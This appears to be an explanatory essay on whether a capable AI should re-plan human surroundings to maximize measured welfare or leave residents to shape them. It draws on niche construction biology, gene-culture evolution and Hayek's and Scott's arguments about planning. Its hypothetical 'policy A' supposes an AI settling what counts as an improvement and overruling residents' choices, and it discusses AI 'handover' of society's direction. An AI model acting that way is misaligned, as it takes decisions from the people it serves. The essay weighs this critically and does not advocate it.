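# Should a Powerful AI Optimize Human Environments or Leave People to Shape Them?

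## What is the choice between optimizing an environment and letting people shape it?

People live mostly in surroundings that earlier people made, such as drained fields, roads, houses, schools and laws. These surroundings shape the bodies, skills and values of those who grow up in them. Until now, people have created them without AI, usually without a plan, but a capable enough AI system could take over much of this work. Suppose a community asks such a system to improve living conditions. The system could work out which arrangement would leave people best off and then bring it about. Or it could offer people its knowledge and labour and let them decide how to shape their surroundings.

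### How organisms make their surroundings

In biology, niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings and so change the pressures that act on them and their descendants. Beavers, the usual example, fell trees, dam streams and live in lodges in the ponds that form behind the dams. The ponds change the river's flow, the cycling of nutrients and the mix of plants and animals on the banks. *Ecological Inheritance and Cultural Inheritance* (Odling-Smee and Laland, 2012) points out that these changes affect which traits benefit later beavers. The physical change can be large. On one mountain stream, the measured stretches grew from 837 to 918 metres in the 26 years after people introduced beavers, and in one of those years the beavers had 25 ponds, according to *Vegetation and Landscape Shift After Beaver Settlement in a Mountainous Area*.

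Every organism disturbs its surroundings a little, so the term "niche construction" needs a threshold. In *An introduction to niche construction theory*, Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) require that the organism significantly change its environment and that the change alter selection pressures on that organism or another. They use a third criterion, whether a population has actually evolved in response, to decide when niche construction affects evolution. Odling-Smee and Laland are stricter and use the term only when there is an evolutionary consequence.

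An ecological inheritance is the altered environment that one generation leaves to the next. A young beaver inherits the dam, the lake and the lodge, along with a community of microbes, insects and plants that thrives only in beaver country. Unlike genes, which come once from two parents, an ecological inheritance comes throughout life from many individuals, who need not be relatives. It can also last after upkeep stops. *Beaver-generated disturbance extends beyond active dam sites to enhance stream morphodynamics* reports that beavers on two Montana streams keep a dam site active for an average of three years, but the breached remains persist much longer. Ten kilometres of one of those streams held 9 working dams and 21 abandoned ones.

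Humans also construct niches, mainly through practices they learn from each other, such as farming, building, law and writing. This is called cultural niche construction. A child born in a town that depends on an irrigation canal inherits the canal, the rules for sharing its water, and adults who know how to work the sluices. Odling-Smee and Laland's list of what people inherit includes terraces, roads, schools, hospitals and police forces, as well as waste and pollution.

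Some cultural practices have changed human genes (dairy farming is the best-studied case), but that takes many generations, and a town that re-plans itself will see results much sooner. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* uses a wider definition of cultural niche construction that is more useful for such a town, because it also covers cultural practices that affect other culturally transmitted traits. For example, when a town builds a school, more people learn to read, and reading then changes what they want from the town.

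Biologists agree that niche construction happens but disagree about whether it counts as an evolutionary process in its own right. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, accept that organisms and environments often affect each other, but argue that this falls well short of mutual adaptation, because organisms become better fitted to their environments over time while environments have no fitness to improve. They may well be right, but the choice facing an AI depends only on what both sides accept, that organisms and environments affect each other.

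### Lewontin's equations

The American biologist Richard Lewontin gave this two-way influence its best-known form in 1983. He was arguing against a picture in which the world poses a fixed problem and natural selection shapes the organism into a solution, as a locksmith files a key to fit a lock. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, wrote the picture down as a pair of equations:

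dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O is the state of the organisms, meaning the traits of a population, and E is the state of their environment, meaning temperature, food, shelter and depth of water. dO/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which O and E change over time, and f and g are rules for calculating those rates from the present state. O appears in f because different species respond differently to the same conditions. But g depends only on E, which means that the environment changes through geology and weather and the organisms do not affect it.

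Levins and Lewontin kept the first equation and added one letter to the second:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

Each quantity now helps drive the other, so mathematicians call the equations coupled. Levins and Lewontin illustrate this with the sea lion, which descends from a land carnivore. At first the water was a marginal part of that animal's life. A slight change in its body let it use the water more, so the water mattered more, and selection on the shape of its limbs grew stronger. At each step the sea shaped the animal and the animal made the sea more a part of its environment, so it doesn't help to ask which one caused the other.

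The equations predict nothing until f and g are specified. Leaving O out of the second equation was reasonable. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) quotes Lewontin's later view that modern biology could not have made its progress without that separation, even though he thought it had become a barrier.

The coupling between organism and environment matters to anyone who wants to improve an environment, for two reasons. First, a change in either one can improve a poor fit between them. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* gives the example of *Anolis* lizards, which seek out warmer places when it is cold and so partly escape selection for hardier bodies. Second, a forecast can go badly wrong if it assumes that either the organism or the environment stays fixed.

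*Socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2013) models an imaginary river settlement named WetTown. The model tracks the settlement's size, its distance from the river, the height of its levees (the embankments that hold the river back) and the residents' awareness of flood risk. A flood raises awareness immediately. Awareness then decays at a constant proportional rate, and as people forget, they build closer to the water, where the trade is. Levees keep out the ordinary floods that would have reminded them of the risk, and also raise the water level when the river is high. As a result, the settlement has fewer floods but occasionally a catastrophic one. An engineer who calculated a levee's benefit by assuming that every house would stay where it is would overstate that benefit, because the levee leads people to build closer to the river.

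Some evidence suggests that real towns behave this way. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee went up, building on the protected floodplain sped up more than it did in the surrounding county. That comparison accounts for general growth, but it cannot fully rule out that towns put levees where they already expected to build. The researchers also think regulation has since gradually reversed the effect in the United States. If they are right, people can notice a loop of this kind and change it.

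### Goal, means and work

Outcome optimization means choosing the arrangement that scores highest on a stated measure of how well people live, no matter who chooses it. Agency is people's capacity, alone or together, to form aims and change their surroundings to suit those aims. Flourishing is a human life going well as a whole, whichever account of a good life one accepts. Philosophers disagree about the right account (pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as health and friendship), and both policies have to operate without an agreed answer.

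The choice is not simply between AI and people, since people can optimize outcomes too. A town council does this when it clears a neighbourhood because a cost-benefit study favours it. Exercising agency together can also be hard on individuals, since a majority of residents might vote to close somebody's shop.

Who chooses the goal, who chooses the means and who does the work are also separate questions. When a family hires a builder to fix a leaking roof, the family chooses the goal, a dry house. The builder chooses most of the means, such as the slates and fixings, and does all the work, but the family still controls its home. The family would lose that control if the builder decided they would be happier in a flat by the station and moved them there, even if the builder was right.

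Handover means giving AI systems final authority over the direction of society. It concerns who sets society's goals, so an AI could do nearly all of a society's work without a handover. Both people who worry about AI "taking over" a task and people who defend AI help often focus on the work instead.

In practice, it can be hard to separate the goal from the means. A builder asked for "a dry house" has little to interpret, but a request to "improve living conditions" leaves almost everything open, so whoever decides what counts as an improvement chooses most of the goal.

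### A town on a river

A hypothetical river town of 8,000 people asks an AI to improve living conditions. The river floods, and the well that supplies much of the drinking water is polluted. The main street has a lively market, but people who sleep above it complain about the noise. Under policy A, the AI builds a model of the residents' welfare and re-plans the town to score highest on it. Under policy B, the AI supplies knowledge and labour, and the residents decide what to do.

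| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the goal | Residents make the request; the AI settles what counts as better | Residents, who can revise it as they go |
| Who chooses the means | The AI | Residents, from options that they or the AI propose |
| Who does the work | Mostly the AI and its machines | Mostly the AI and its machines, plus whatever residents prefer to do themselves |

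The bottom row is nearly the same in both columns. Policy B does not ask anybody to dig by hand.

Under policy B, the residents enter Lewontin's second equation directly, because their wants and skills change the town. Under policy A, they enter it only through what the AI measures about them. If the AI measured nothing, they would be adjusting to surroundings that change independently of them, as in the older picture. A good model of welfare keeps them far from that extreme, though how far depends on how much of their lives the model captures.

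None of this makes much difference for the well. Clean water raises the score on any reasonable measure of welfare, and residents who know what is in the water will vote to clean it up. People also don't have to become a different sort of person to benefit from clean water. Both policies would therefore clean the water, though they might differ over how. If neighbours meet at the well, residents may want to treat the water where it is, while a planner who didn't know about the meetings might cap the well and lay pipes.

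The floods are a mixed case. Both policies are meant to reduce deaths and ruined houses, and both have to account for the fact that a levee encourages people to settle near the river. Policy A can do this by forecasting where people will build, or by forbidding them to build there. Policy B has to rely on residents keeping the danger in mind, and information alone may not achieve that. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, of whom 90% named past experience of flooding as the main source of their awareness and only 5% mentioned official information.

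The two policies differ in how they handle the street. Noise and lost sleep are easy to measure, but what the market does for people is much harder to quantify. A stallholder extends credit to a regular, a teenager learns to haggle, and a widower buys one onion a day for the conversation. An AI under policy A might move the market to a hall at the edge of town, with good parking. Residents under policy B might do the same, ban deliveries before seven, pay for thicker windows, or leave the street alone.

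Better measurement would narrow the gap, but it might not close it, because the street also shapes the people whose welfare the AI is measuring. In a toy model, E is how lively the street is, O is how lively the residents like it, and their dissatisfaction is (E − O)². People get used to what they have, so dO/dt = k(E − O), with k positive. If the street is then fixed at any level, the gap between street and taste shrinks by the factor e^(−kt). If k is 0.2 a year, less than a seventh of the gap remains after ten years. A silent street and a roaring one both end with contented residents and a perfect score. The plans differ only in the discomfort along the way, and on that count the best street by this measure is whichever one people already like. For the well, dissatisfaction is just the amount of pollution, whatever people are used to, so the measure gives the same answer for everybody.

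Real tastes surely adapt less than this, and people still need sleep on a loud street. But to the extent that tastes do adapt, the AI cannot choose the right street from the residents' future satisfaction alone. It also has to judge whether the town should raise people who grow up with the market or people who grow up with the quiet. Policy B has the same problem, because today's residents would vote with tastes that today's street gave them. They would also be deciding for children who have no vote, and they might well keep a market that wears out everyone who lives above it.

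## What does the evidence show about how humans made their own habitats?

People were altering the land long before there were towns. In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) use a global reconstruction of past populations and land use to estimate that people already lived on nearly three quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago, including more than 95% of temperate woodland and 90% of tropical woodland. Those people burned, hunted, planted and spread useful species, and much of the land that conservationists now call wild has a long history of such use. The figures come from a model because there are no population records from that time, and they count all inhabited land as shaped by people, whether it was a forest with a few hunters or a valley full of farms.

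*From Pleistocene to Holocene* (Watkins, 2017) uses excavations to trace the shift from foraging to farming in one region, southwest Asia. At Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee, archaeologists found seeds from as many as 120 species of grasses, cereals and legumes that people had gathered 23,000 years ago. Some groups began to cultivate a few such plants around 11,500 years ago, but farming took at least another two thousand years to become effective. In under 4,000 years, settlements grew about tenfold in area and their buildings became four times as dense, which suggests that communities grew by a factor of 60 or even 100. It seems unlikely that anyone planned this. Meanwhile, domesticated wheat almost lost the ability to sow itself, so the crop and the farmers came to depend on each other.

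### From a practice to a gene

It is harder to show that the altered land then altered people, because this requires evidence of two steps. A learned practice must change a resource, such as the amount of milk or standing water. That change must then affect which people leave more descendants, because of either a gene they carry or a second practice they follow.

*Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* describes how a cultural practice can change selection on another trait. In the model, each person either follows the practice (N) or doesn't (n), and has one of two forms of the other trait, T or t. People with t have a fitness of 1, meaning a standard number of surviving children. People with T have a fitness of 1 + σ₁ if they follow the practice and 1 + σ₂ if they don't. If N is dairying and T is a gene for digesting milk, with σ₁ = 0.04 and σ₂ = 0,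 the gene has an advantage only among dairying people. If everyone practices dairying, the ratio of T to t grows by 4% a generation, and T takes about 117 generations to go from 1% of the population to half. At 28 years a generation, that is about 3,300 years.

T can also be a practice that children learn from their parents, and then it can spread even if it harms the people who follow it. In one worked example, T reduces fitness by 20% among people who follow N and by 60% among everyone else, but children with one T parent adopt T about 65% of the time. Depending on where the population starts, either everyone ends up following both practices or no one follows either. In the first case, T persists even though each family has a fifth fewer surviving children than it would without T.

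This model leaves out the resource and makes fitness depend directly on the practice. When modellers include a resource that builds up or runs down over generations, the results also include time lags, momentum and sudden shifts, according to Laland and colleagues. For example, a population may still be adapting to what its great-grandparents did to the soil long after the practice has stopped.

### Milk

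Most people gradually stop producing lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, after early childhood. Some populations carry gene variants that keep production going, a trait called lactase persistence. In the textbook account, herding made milk plentiful, adults who could digest it were better nourished and had more children, and their descendants relied on milk even more.

Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this account directly in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. They assembled 6,899 animal fat residues from prehistoric pots at 554 sites, used carbon isotopes to tell milk fat from other fats, and mapped milk use from 7000 BC to AD 1500. They compared this map with ancient DNA from more than 1,700 people. In their statistical models, the strength of selection for lactase persistence varied across places and times with a candidate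 cause, and they judged each cause by how probable it made the recovered DNA.

Milk use explained the variant's spread no better than an assumption of constant selection everywhere, although simulations showed that the method could have detected a link. The timing also fits the textbook account poorly, because Europeans used milk widely from the start of farming but the variant became common only around 2000 BC. Evershed and colleagues then looked at living people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 92% of those without the trait mainly drink cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it, and the two groups have much the same mortality and number of children.

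Hunger and disease explain the spread of lactose tolerance far better. The DNA data are 689 times more probable if selection for the trait followed swings in population size, a stand-in for famine, than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density, a stand-in for infection. Undigested lactose can cause diarrhoea, which is a nuisance for a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving or already losing fluid to an infection. People without the trait probably drank milk with little trouble in good years but died from it when food was short or disease was spreading.

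Those ratios compare each cause only with constant selection, and both stand-ins come from radiocarbon dates, so they are indirect evidence of hunger and illness. Strength of sunlight also explained the data better than constant selection. That fits an older idea that milk helped people in dark climates absorb calcium, but sunlight follows latitude and might only reflect where the variant started. People still made the surroundings that favoured the gene, though those surroundings were much harsher than the textbook account suggests. Nobody could have benefited from the gene without dairying, and farming also helped to bring the crop failures, crowded villages and animal diseases.

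Researchers still disagree about when the variant reached Europe and when selection favored it. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* finds strong selection until about 100 generations ago and a decline since. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* detects selection only in the historical period, and reports that the variant was absent from Europe until herders from the Eurasian steppe arrived in the Bronze Age. Evershed and colleagues date the earliest carrier to about 4700–4600 BC, well before that migration.

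South Asia is the world's largest dairy producer, yet selection explains very little of how common the lactase persistence variant is in most groups there. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025) analysed about 8,000 genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and found that the share of ancestry from steppe herders almost completely accounts for the variant's frequency in these groups (r² = 0.97). The exceptions are the only two herding peoples in the data, the Toda of South India and the Gujjar of Pakistan. About 90% of them have the trait, far more than their ancestry predicts, and the DNA around the gene points to strong selection.

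*Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders eat a lot of dairy food but mostly lack lactase persistence. They can probably do this partly because making yogurt or cheese lowers the lactose in milk, as *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains. Such recipes can let people eat dairy without the mutation, and a community can adopt one in much less than 3,300 years.

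### Malaria and maize

The sickle-cell case, summarized in *Evolutionary Responses to a Constructed Niche* (Hünemeier, Amorim and colleagues, 2012), involves a longer chain of causes. Kwa-speaking farmers in West Africa cleared forest to grow yams, rain collected in the clearings, and the mosquitoes that carry malaria bred there. The increase in malaria favoured the sickle variant of a haemoglobin gene, because one copy protects against malaria. Two copies cause sickle-cell disease.

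We can estimate the harm from such a gene with a standard result in population genetics. If people with one copy have a fitness of 1, those with no copy have 1 − s because of malaria, and those with two have 1 − d because of the disease, the variant settles at a frequency of s/(s + d). If malaria reduces fitness by a tenth and the disease always kills before parenthood, the frequency is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Roughly one newborn in six then has a single copy and is protected, and one in 120 has the disease. If people drain the pools and malaria disappears, s falls to zero and the variant does only harm, but it takes many generations to become rare.

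The mechanism is sound, but the history is less certain. *Genetic comparison of sickle cell anaemia cohorts* cites two estimates of the mutation's age, about 7,300 years and about 22,000 years. *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation* supports a single origin and rejects some geneticists' earlier view that the mutation arose several times as farming spread, 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. If the oldest date is right, yam farming did not cause the mutation, but it could still have made it common, which is all the argument requires. The farming link goes back to 1958, when the anthropologist Frank Livingstone compared the gene's distribution in West Africa with the spread of agriculture. That comparison cannot separate the effects of forest clearing from those of other changes that came with farming, such as bigger villages and migration.

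Hünemeier and colleagues studied 230Cys, a variant of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells export cholesterol. The variant occurs only in people with Native American ancestry and reduces cholesterol export by 27% in laboratory cells. The researchers suggest that it helped people survive food shortages when early maize harvests failed. Today it is associated with low levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and with metabolic disease.

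The data cover 1,905 people, but the link to maize rests on seven populations in Mexico and Central America. The study compared the variant's frequency in each population with the age of pollen from maize or its wild relatives at a nearby site. The frequency is 24% among the Zapotec, near pollen about 9,200 years old, and 10% among the Cabecar of Costa Rica, near pollen about 3,100 years old. The rank correlation across the seven populations is high, at 0.94. In a separate test, the variant's frequency differed more between Mesoamerica and South America than chance would readily explain.

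The case is suggestive at best, though. Seven peoples is a small number, and neighbouring peoples share ancestors, so they are not independent trials. Farmers and foragers across the whole sample did not differ significantly. Hünemeier and colleagues reasonably reply that Andean farmers relied much less on maize. But the Xavante of Brazil, whom they class as foragers, have the variant at 31%, higher than any of their Mesoamerican groups. The sample included only 21 Xavante, so that figure may also be due to chance.

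### Improving things without understanding them

None of these farmers knew anything about genes. People also often use practices that work well without understanding them. Bitter manioc, a root crop from South America, contains compounds that release cyanide. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them.

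Boiling alone removes manioc's bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide does damage that builds up over years. A cook who dropped the other, tedious steps would save hours of work and see her family stay well for a long time. She would have good reason to think the steps were useless, yet she is better off copying her mother. When traders took manioc to Africa, the full set of steps did not always come with it, and in some places poorly processed roots still cause konzo, a disease that paralyses the legs.

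The Tukanoans' way of preparing manioc shows that a practice can work well even when its users don't fully understand why, but nobody observed how they developed it. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) reproduced such a process in the laboratory. Participants adjusted weights on the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a metre-long sloping track. They worked in chains of five, and each person made five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next.

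The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the centre of mass lies at the start. The wheels became faster along the chains, but participants at the end were no better than those at the beginning at predicting which of two wheels would win. In a second set of chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore that factor and neglect the other.

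The prediction test could miss an intuitive understanding of the wheel that people couldn't apply to the test questions. The task also made learning easy, because every attempt produced an exact speed within seconds. With manioc, people get feedback only after years, if at all, so improvement there must have relied more on faithful copying and on how well whole families fared. Even so, the experiment shows that people can make something well without understanding how it works.

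*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) reviews experiments on how invented languages change as people learn and use them. Participants learned made-up names for coloured shapes, and the next person learned from whatever they could reproduce. When the only task was to remember the words, the language lost more and more of its distinctions, until it was easy to learn but nearly useless. When pairs also had to communicate with the language before passing it on, it developed a system in which parts of a word stood for parts of the meaning. No such system developed when a single pair kept using the language without teaching it to anyone. The structure depended on the language being both passed on to new learners and used to communicate, though participants were only trying to learn the words and use them.

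People can also see a bad fit and fix it deliberately. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives the example of Sweden, where people drove on the left in cars with the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. The country switched to driving on the right in 1967. He also describes a fit that is much harder to undo, in which cars made spread-out suburbs practical and the people who live there now need cars.

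### The damage

A process that improves whatever gets through its filters will also produce things that are bad for people. Farming is the largest example. Hünemeier and colleagues cite studies in which Mesoamerican health indices worsened between about 8,000 and 500 years ago. The Maya got some 75% of their calories from maize, so one failed crop could leave them short of food for the year. Crops planted close together also catch diseases more easily than wild plants, and stored grain rots. Village life exposed people to dirty water and infections that kill small children, and those who lived beside their herds caught diseases from the animals.

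Skeletons are difficult evidence of health because an illness marks bone only if the person survives it for a while, so a marked skeleton may have belonged to one of the hardier villagers. Early farmers may have been less healthy than foragers, but they were far more numerous. The world's population grew from about 4.4 million when farming began to about 990 million at the start of the industrial revolution, according to estimates in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024). Farming fed more people from the same amount of land, so population growth alone doesn't show that farmers were healthier or happier than foragers.

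People began damaging the land before they farmed it. Watkins describes hunters in the Levant using up their preferred prey one species after another. The largest animals were nearly gone by 40,000 years ago, then red deer and fallow deer became scarce, and people turned to gazelle and finally to hares, birds and fish. Each step took more work for less meat. Farming later brought deforestation and erosion. In Neolithic Europe, populations boomed and then crashed region by region, and Evershed and colleagues used these swings to track famine. The crashes are well established, but bad weather, disease and exhausted fields can each cause one, so it is uncertain what share of them people caused.

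Waring and colleagues argue that such damage has a systematic cause. Groups that extract more from their surroundings tend to grow and displace or absorb their neighbours, and the larger group then extracts still more. Rules that protect a resource usually come only after the group has grown and the damage has appeared. That sequence can work for a lake or a forest, because a society that manages its own forest well keeps the benefit and may outlast one that doesn't. It fails at the scale of the planet, because selection requires a population of competing units and there is only one Earth. Competition between countries and companies also continues to reward extraction. The habits that made humans so successful would then hinder efforts to solve global problems.

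As evidence, Waring and colleagues point out that carbon emissions per person rise with a country's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, and that large companies' emissions rise with revenue. Neither correlation shows that selection between groups is happening, because people would burn fuel for comfort even if countries didn't compete. Waring and colleagues accept that most evidence for selection between cultural groups comes from case studies, and that the models leave out foresight. They also name counterexamples, including the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Montreal Protocol, under which competing countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect global cooperation to be slow and fragile, but it falls well short of showing that cooperation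 will fail.

### Does niche construction deserve a theory of its own?

Biologists have argued for decades about whether practices like dairying count as evolutionary processes. In *The niche construction perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), four sceptics and Kevin Lala (then Laland), a leading advocate of the idea, worked out where they differed. The sceptics count only processes that directly change how common gene variants are, such as natural selection, mutation, migration and random drift. They exclude dairying because it changes the environment, and natural selection then changes which variants are common. Advocates answer that this leaves out half of the explanation, because dairying steers selection in a particular direction for generations, and a different practice would have steered it differently.

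Both camps acknowledge that much of the disagreement depends on what "evolutionary process" means. The sceptics use the term more tidily, but the advocates have a stronger case on research practice, because a biologist who takes the environment as given may never ask who made it.

In *Not by Selection Alone*, Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025) propose a larger change. They argue that researchers on genes and culture have looked almost entirely for selection and have therefore found little else. They want researchers to study drift (chance changes in how common a gene variant is) and migration too, since culture affects both. Farming increases populations, which weakens drift, and boats, marriage rules and trade routes affect who has children with whom. The paper cites an analysis of ancient European DNA in which directional selection accounted for only about 2.35% of the changes in how common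 variants were.

Their main example of migration is the kula, a ring of gift exchange among islands off Papua New Guinea, in which mostly men made the voyages. Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, are similar all round the ring, while DNA that passes through mothers differs from island to island, as one would expect if travelling men left children behind. A second study found more shared ancestry among the kula islands than among those outside, but traced the ties back thousands of years, before any archaeological sign of the kula. Kinship may have helped to create the exchange, as well as resulting from it.

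The South Asian milk study supports the wider approach. For most of South Asia, the better explanation for the milk-digesting gene is that herders moved in and had children. A researcher who looked only for selection would see that people in the region drink milk and assume that this explained the gene.

If the sceptics are right about the word "process", niche construction can't be ranked alongside natural selection as a cause of adaptation. The evidence from pots, genomes and pollen would not change, and neither would its weak points, such as the maize result's reliance on seven populations. Kasser and colleagues' proposal affects how to read any single gene map, because a common variant may have arrived with migrants. It hardly affects the evidence from the Toda and the Gujjar, whose ancestry cannot account for their genes. Neither argument affects the evidence of the hunters' loss of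 the deer, or the wheel and language experiments, which involved no genetic change.

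## Does that history give a reason to leave the shaping to humans?

The mixed record of how humans have shaped their habitats doesn't settle who should shape them from now on. Drawing a policy from that history also requires premises about what people know, what makes a life good, or how people discover their mistakes. Four arguments add such premises, and some hold up much better than others when the planner is a capable AI.

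### Knowledge that stays with the residents

One argument is that good decisions about a place depend on facts that different residents hold, many of them unwritten, and that nobody can collect those facts centrally in time to use them. A planner would then decide worse than the residents, however well it reasoned.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, made this case against central economic planning. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine stands idle. Statistics omit these details because they group together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be important. Hayek concluded that decisions should be made by the "man on the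 spot", who needs only a little information from elsewhere and can get much of it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who have never heard of the mine use less tin.

Hayek also thought that customs store knowledge, because people benefit from rules whose purpose they don't understand. The cooks who make manioc safe are an example. A planner who asked them to justify each step would get poor answers and might cut a step that prevents paralysis.

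The political scientist James Scott made a similar case about places in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical know-how that people gain by doing, such as a pilot's feel for one particular harbour. Formal rules depend on this know-how more than they seem to. Scott reports that when Parisian taxi drivers wanted to protest, they obeyed every traffic regulation, which brought traffic to a halt.

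Scott's main urban example is Brasília, the capital Brazil's government built in the late 1950s on a sparsely populated plateau. Holston (1989), in *Premises and Paradoxes*, describes the journey there as a separation from the familiar Brazil of crowded cities and small town squares. The plan put housing, work and traffic in separate zones and eliminated street corners, where people elsewhere in Brazil met their neighbours. Residents coined the word *brasilite*, roughly "Brasília-itis", for what daily life there lacked. By 1980, Scott notes, three quarters of the population lived in settlements the plan had not anticipated, and the planned city held less than half the people its designers had projected.

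*Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong 1999), a review of Scott's book, places the book at the end of the long campaign that Hayek's school fought against central planning. But Brasília is weaker evidence for Hayek's point than it looks, because its designers knew that Brazilians liked street life. They disapproved of the traditional street and designed it out. The city therefore shows what happens when planners overrule a practice that people value, but it is less informative about whether a planner who wanted to learn from residents could have done so.

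A capable AI might well learn from them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI undermines Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn skills and observations that used to stay in people's heads into data that others can use, and it can process far more of that data at once. Their model compares a business whose local sites, such as cafes, all belong to headquarters with one where each local manager owns a site. In the model, local ownership works better as long as only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a cafe's oven without that knowledge, and managers who own the oven have more reason to learn what the neighbours like.

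Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to be better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the return on extra effort. α is the fraction of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get alone, and K is the number of sites whose information headquarters can process. With ten cafes and α = 0.5, if headquarters can process information from only two cafes, coordination has to multiply the return about eightfold to guarantee that central ownership is better. If headquarters can process information from all ten, a factor of about 1.6 is enough, even though the cafes and their customers are the same.

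Companies began to centralize this kind of decision long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that in the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also move knowledge the other way, giving somebody who runs a single restaurant all of headquarters' know-how in marketing, supply chains and forecasting. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this, but expect central control to prevail where sites depend heavily on one another. That would make the river town's levees a better candidate for central control than its market stalls. Their model also assumes that everyone agrees on a measure of output, such as a cafe chain's profits, and the town has no such measure.

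A deeper reply is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist yet. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, a portable tape player that couldn't record. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for such a device, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed, so no survey could have found the demand beforehand.

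The example shows that somebody has to try things, but Morita ran a large company and overruled his own staff, and an AI could make the same sort of bet. We also lack good tests of how a central planner would cope with wants that people haven't formed yet. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) simulates several kinds of planner, but its central planner receives a noisy signal of existing demand. The paper also notes that its planners do not yet face a common problem of discovery.

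So the argument from stored knowledge gives a reason to consult residents closely and let them act on what only they know, but a much weaker reason to let them decide once an AI also knows most of what they know. Some people in the AI industry would disagree. DBx (2026) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which cites Hayek to argue that a centralized intelligence faces the same difficulty as a central planner.

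### Making a home as part of a good life

The next argument doesn't depend on the planner's ignorance at all. It runs:

1. Humans make their own habitats, and doing so is part of what humans are.
2. A good life for any creature includes doing what is part of its nature.
3. So a good human life includes making a habitat, and people who receive their surroundings ready-made miss part of a good life.

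John Stuart Mill came close to this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn and try legal cases, and thought that replacing even the imperfect people of his day with them would be a considerable loss. He compared human nature to a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces, not "a machine to be built after a model." Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* combines this passage with Aristotle's view that flourishing is an activity. If flourishing is an activity, then nobody can do it for someone else, as with exercise.

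David Hume identified the difficulty with such arguments in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. Research on niche construction supports only the claim that humans make habitats. The claim that a creature should do what is in its nature is a moral one, and it looks false when applied to other things humans have regularly done, such as raiding their neighbours.

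Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not anyone is better off. As with early farming, humans may have kept building and clearing land because those who did left more descendants, even if the work made many of them miserable.

Defenders can answer Hume by starting from a claim about value instead of deriving one from human nature. They can say that shaping one's surroundings is worth doing, and that many people would regret having somebody else do it all for them. Similarly, a person who wants to play the piano gains little from a machine that plays it well.

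The argument favours leaving people a real part in shaping their surroundings, but not all of it. Some people care little about shaping a town and find the same satisfaction in music, or in raising children in a house that somebody else designed, and almost nobody wants to design the sewers. An AI might therefore try to satisfy the argument by giving each household a garden and deciding everything else. That may be enough for people who value only the activity of shaping, but people who want their choices to make a difference to the life they share with others also need some say over the market and the levee.

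*The Model and the Tree* goes further and suggests that no outside agent can maximize flourishing, even with a better-specified goal. That seems too strong, because an outside agent can still improve the conditions for flourishing, much as a gardener who can't grow for a tree can water it and keep other plants from shading it.

### People who change with the place

One argument for leaving the shaping to humans is that there is no fixed human nature to design for. Designing the best surroundings for people requires knowing what suits them, but that depends partly on where they grew up, so changing the surroundings also changes what suits people. On this argument, choosing an environment is partly choosing what the people living in it will be like, and the people concerned should make that choice.

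One reply is that human bodies change very little. Everyone needs clean water, sleep, food and a tolerable temperature. Even a useful gene can take thousands of years to spread, so a designer planning fifty years ahead can treat human biology as fixed and use it to rule out many bad town designs.

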